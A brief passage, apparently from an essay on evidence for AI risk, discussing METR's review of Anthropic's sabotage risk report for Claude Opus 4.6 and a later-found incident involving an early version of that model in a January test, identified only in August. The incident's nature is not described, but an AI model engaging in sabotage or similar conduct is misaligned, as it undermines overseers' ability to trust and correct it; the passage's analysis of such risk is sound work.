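Records of ordinary use avoid this problem, but collecting them exposes people to the risk. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) based its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. The fourth incident that Anthropic later found involved an early version of that model during a test in January. Because it happened in a test, it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August.
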